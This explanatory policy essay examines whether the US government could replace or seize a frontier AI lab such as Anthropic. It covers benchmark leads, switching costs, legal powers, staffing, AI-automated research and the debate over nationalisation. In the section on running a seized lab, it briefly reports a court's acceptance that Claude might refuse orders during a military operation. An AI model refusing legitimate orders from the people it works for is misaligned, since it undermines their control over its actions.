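The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads were longer than these figures show.

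A government buys from companies, though, and the model that overtook an OpenAI model was often a newer one from OpenAI. Epoch AI's list of record-holders, grouped by company, shows that OpenAI had the leading model on about 86 percent of days between March 2023 and June 2026, including without a break from 16 April to 18 November 2025. Google took the lead twice in 2025 and lost it within 23 days each time. Anthropic took it with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the Commerce Department's letter.

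A buyer who has to switch cares how much worse the best model from another company is. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap is roughly 12 months of progress.

| Date | Leading model | Best model from another company | Gap in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 | 6.4 |
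| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | xAI's Grok 4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Competitors closed the two widest gaps faster than the last column implies. Google passed o1 in a little over three months, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro in 47 days. By this measure, a customer who lost access to Fable in June and switched to OpenAI gave up about three weeks of progress. But the index averages many skills, so it can hide a large lead in one, such as breaking into computers.

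The lead needed to make switching fail depends on how long the switch takes. Trump gave agencies up to six months to stop using Claude, and rival labs keep improving in the meantime. If the new supplier is three months behind Anthropic, the agency finishes the switch with a model as good as Anthropic's was three months earlier, which is still better than the one it had at the start. If the new supplier is nine months behind, the agency ends up with a model three months behind the one it started with. A six-month switch therefore fails only if the lead exceeds six months, or about seven points. GPT-4's lead did, and o1's did on paper, but no later lead in the table has.

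Competition with China also limits how far behind the frontier a replacement supplier can be. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. An American agency whose new supplier was further behind than that could be using weaker AI than its Chinese counterpart. Both limits would shrink if AI sped up research.

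Freely downloadable models limit how much a government can lose if an AI firm cuts it off, since no supplier can withdraw a model that an agency already has on its own computers. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or six on a stricter test. It warns that the true gap may be larger, because downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests and labs don't always release their best work. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 31B scored nearly nine points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, so a defence ministry that refused Chinese models would be much further behind.

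### Replacing a model already in use

In March 2026 Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, told CNBC that officials had realised they were "dependent on this one provider" (quoted in Reason, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon agreements, so the dependence was probably due to where officials had installed Claude.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of replacing Claude. Replacing it includes testing a new model on each task, rewriting the software around it and getting approval to run it on classified networks. Anthropic's own clearance took 18 months, so a lab starting from nothing could not have replaced it within six months. Civilian agencies that used Claude for ordinary office work began dropping it within days. The government's ability to switch therefore depends on keeping a second supplier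 cleared and installed before a dispute starts, which costs money even when there is no dispute.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, weeks after the Pentagon had excluded the company. MeriTalk reports that the 17 former officials who backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of the harm the exclusion does. They were arguing for Anthropic, and interest in a product does not show that a buyer can't manage without it. Still, a department that bans a supplier also loses access to its future models, and in March the Pentagon could not have known how good Anthropic's next one would be.

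The advantage may not have lasted long. By late June the government was asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, presumably because officials thought it had dangerous abilities too. Other agencies could use Mythos 5 from late June, so the exclusion did not cover the whole government.

### What it would take to run a seized lab

Taking over a lab would mean obtaining its model weights, its code, enough computing power and the people who know how to use them.

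| What an agency would need | What existing law offers | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Priority orders and demands for records under the Defense Production Act, neither of which a court has applied to weights | A clear power to take them |
| Computing power | Priority orders to cloud companies, which already sell it | Money to pay for it |
| Staff | Visa rules for foreigners, and pay | Any way to make people stay |

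The journalist Spencer Ackerman looked for a legal route to nationalisation in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress did not renew that part in 1953. Ackerman concedes that the current Act may not allow outright nationalisation, and suggests that Congress restore the old power when it next renews the law. Failing that, he would wait for the AI boom to collapse, when the government could force prices down to "just pennies shy of confiscatory" or put insolvent labs into receivership, under an appointed manager. This second route is more plausible because a company that needs rescuing can't easily refuse the rescuer's terms, but it works only if the lab is already failing.

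Computing power is the easiest of these for a government to obtain by law, because cloud companies can hardly deny that they supply it. Paying for it would be harder. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about 21 times what Washington spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Customers now pay most of Anthropic's bills, but nearly 30 percent of its revenue comes from outside the United States, and foreign companies might not want to send their data to a lab owned by the American government.

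The weights alone would give an agency only the current model. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model as second of 148 when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and 61st of 240 in a later update. If downloadable models stay four to six months behind the best ones, and a government seized the world's best model but couldn't improve it, anyone could download an equally good model for free about half a year later.

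Most of the long-term value lies with the staff. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what leading researchers earn. Congress could get around this by having the government own the lab and hire a contractor to run it, as it does with the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Higher pay may not be enough to keep researchers, though. If the government took over only Anthropic, its researchers could move to OpenAI, which is also in San Francisco. If it took over every lab, they would have nowhere comparable to go in the country, but the government would lose the competition that lets it replace one supplier with another.

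An agency would also have to trust models that the seized company had trained. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Claude might refuse orders during a military operation, and that risk would remain under a new owner until someone retrained the model.

### Research that needs fewer researchers

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led, so the figure doesn't mean that the company could have lost a quarter of its researchers without slowing down. Even if 26 percent is too high, such a steep rise in six months suggests that the labs are starting to need fewer people for the same work.

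Automation would make a lab less dependent on its staff, which would weaken one of its reasons for resisting the government. In the earlier example, a clause worth 10 to the Pentagon was not worth including because resignations would have cost the firm 15. If automation cut the firm's loss to 5, including the clause would produce a joint gain of 5, and the Pentagon could pay the firm to accept it.

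Automation would also make a seized lab easier to run. Seizure ends the talks for good, so by Muthoo's reasoning the threat of it changes the terms only if seizure would be worth more to the government than the 45 it gets from a deal. If a seized lab were worth 25 because its researchers left and its models went out of date, the threat would gain the government nothing. If the lab could keep improving with a tenth of its staff and were worth 60, the government could insist on 60, leaving the firm with 40.

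The firm would gain something as well. An automated lab could pull further ahead of its competitors, which would make it harder to replace.

### What officials know about unreleased models

Officials can act on a lab's lead only if they know about it. Epoch AI's index leaves out models that a lab uses only internally, so it may understate how far ahead a lab is. The labs let American testers see many models before release, but since Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, no federal rule has required a lab to report a model that it never intends to sell. California requires the largest developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these depend on what each company chose to assess.

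Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that Amodei's September essay called for evaluation and scrutiny inside the labs. Evaluators with an employee's access could observe a training run in progress, see which models the company's researchers were using, and check claims such as the 26 percent figure. They could tell officials about a lead in time for them to act on it.

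How much evaluators can help a government depends on whom they answer to. Evaluators who work under a voluntary agreement with a lab may owe it confidentiality, and the lab could end the agreement when it most wanted privacy. To help the government, they would need a legal duty to report and protection from dismissal. A lab that accepted those terms would lose bargaining power because it could no longer surprise anyone, but officials would have less reason to seize it out of fear of what they couldn't see.

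### The argument over public ownership

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) begins its case for a takeover with the dangers that the labs themselves describe. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Ackerman asks why a few rich men should control such a technology. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, perhaps because France paid the owners heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) that the owners should get nothing, because this is a "sovereignty question". The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle, because it requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. His argument also doesn't show that a government would be a safer owner, especially one that wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons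 than Anthropic did.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a narrower proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Anthropic's record share sale in November makes such a rejection look unlikely for now.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 2 June would take half of each large AI company through a one-time 50 percent tax payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). The shares would go to a public fund with votes and board seats. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the fund control, because the founders' special share would still outvote them on most matters. The power to block decisions, which Sanders also wants, would have to come from the law.

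Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that officials would choose which labs and technical methods survive, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He cites airlines, whose regulator protected them from competition for so long that its own chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped to abolish it. He also points out that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over a lab could influence what its chatbots tell people. Thierer's arguments apply most strongly to permanent ownership in ordinary times, and less to an emergency in which one lab has built something the state can't safely leave in private hands.

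In June, David Sacks raised the same worry about speech, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared a "central government AI" that could watch citizens and decide what they read (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD showed that this fusion can happen without nationalisation. A stake approved by Congress would at least have published terms.

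Hours after Sacks's warning, Trump told reporters he was discussing a "partnership" that would give the public a share of the companies' success. According to Ma, Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. In March 2026 Altman said it might be better if the government built human-level AI itself, though he thought that unlikely on the current path (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him). A lab has reasons to offer shares, since a government that owns part of a company loses money by harming it. According to Il Foglio, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, accuses the labs of talking about state intervention to escape copyright lawsuits and steady their finances.

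### Evidence that would settle these questions

The Pentagon's records of replacing Claude would show how long each system took to move, what the move cost and which tasks the new model did worse, and so whether one lab can stand in for another. If officials asked for an exception to use Mythos or its successors, that would be strong evidence that they couldn't find a substitute.

The next renewal of the Defense Production Act will show whether Congress wants the president to be able to requisition a lab. A court would still have to decide whether the law covers model weights. It is harder to test in advance whether a seized lab could keep improving its models, but if a lab lost many of its senior researchers and kept releasing better models, that would suggest it could. Independent evaluators could also repeat Anthropic's measurement with their own ratings.

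The terms of the evaluators' access will matter most for whether officials could see a dangerous lead coming. If evaluators can tell the government about a model before the company announces it, and do so at least once, officials will have a warning system. If they can report only to the company, the government will still learn about the most capable models only when the labs choose to tell it.
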